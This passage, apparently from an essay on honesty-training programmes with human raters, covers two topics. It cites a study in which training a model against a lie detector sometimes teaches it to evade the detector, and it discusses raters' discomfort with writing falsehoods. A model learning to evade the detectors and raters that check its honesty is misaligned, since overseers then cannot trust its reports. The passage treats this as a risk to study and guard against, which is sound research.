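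Better raters do not guarantee more honest models. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training a model against a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector. Raters also act as detectors, so a developer that trains on their verdicts should sometimes compare the model's reports with evidence that raters never see, such as records of an agent's actions.

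### Writers' discomfort

Some raters may dislike writing falsehoods, especially when an employer asks them to. Before Capture the Narrative, students tended to disagree that they would create misinformation on an employer's instructions. Most also expected to feel guilt or regret if they spread it deliberately. Raters should be able to decline without losing pay. Organisers can avoid subjects such as illness or abuse, and they should tell everyone who reads a false answer what was wrong with it.

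Too little discomfort may also be a problem. After the contest, students reported less shame and anxiety about spreading misinformation, and less need to correct it, although their stated ethical views did not change. Vassar and colleagues suggest that a competition without real consequences can weaken people's reluctance to mislead others, but without a control group, they can't be sure that the contest caused the change. They recommend weekly debriefs. A developer could use these to ask writers how they feel about the work, and could ask writers and readers the same questions during the trial to see whether the writers' answers change more.
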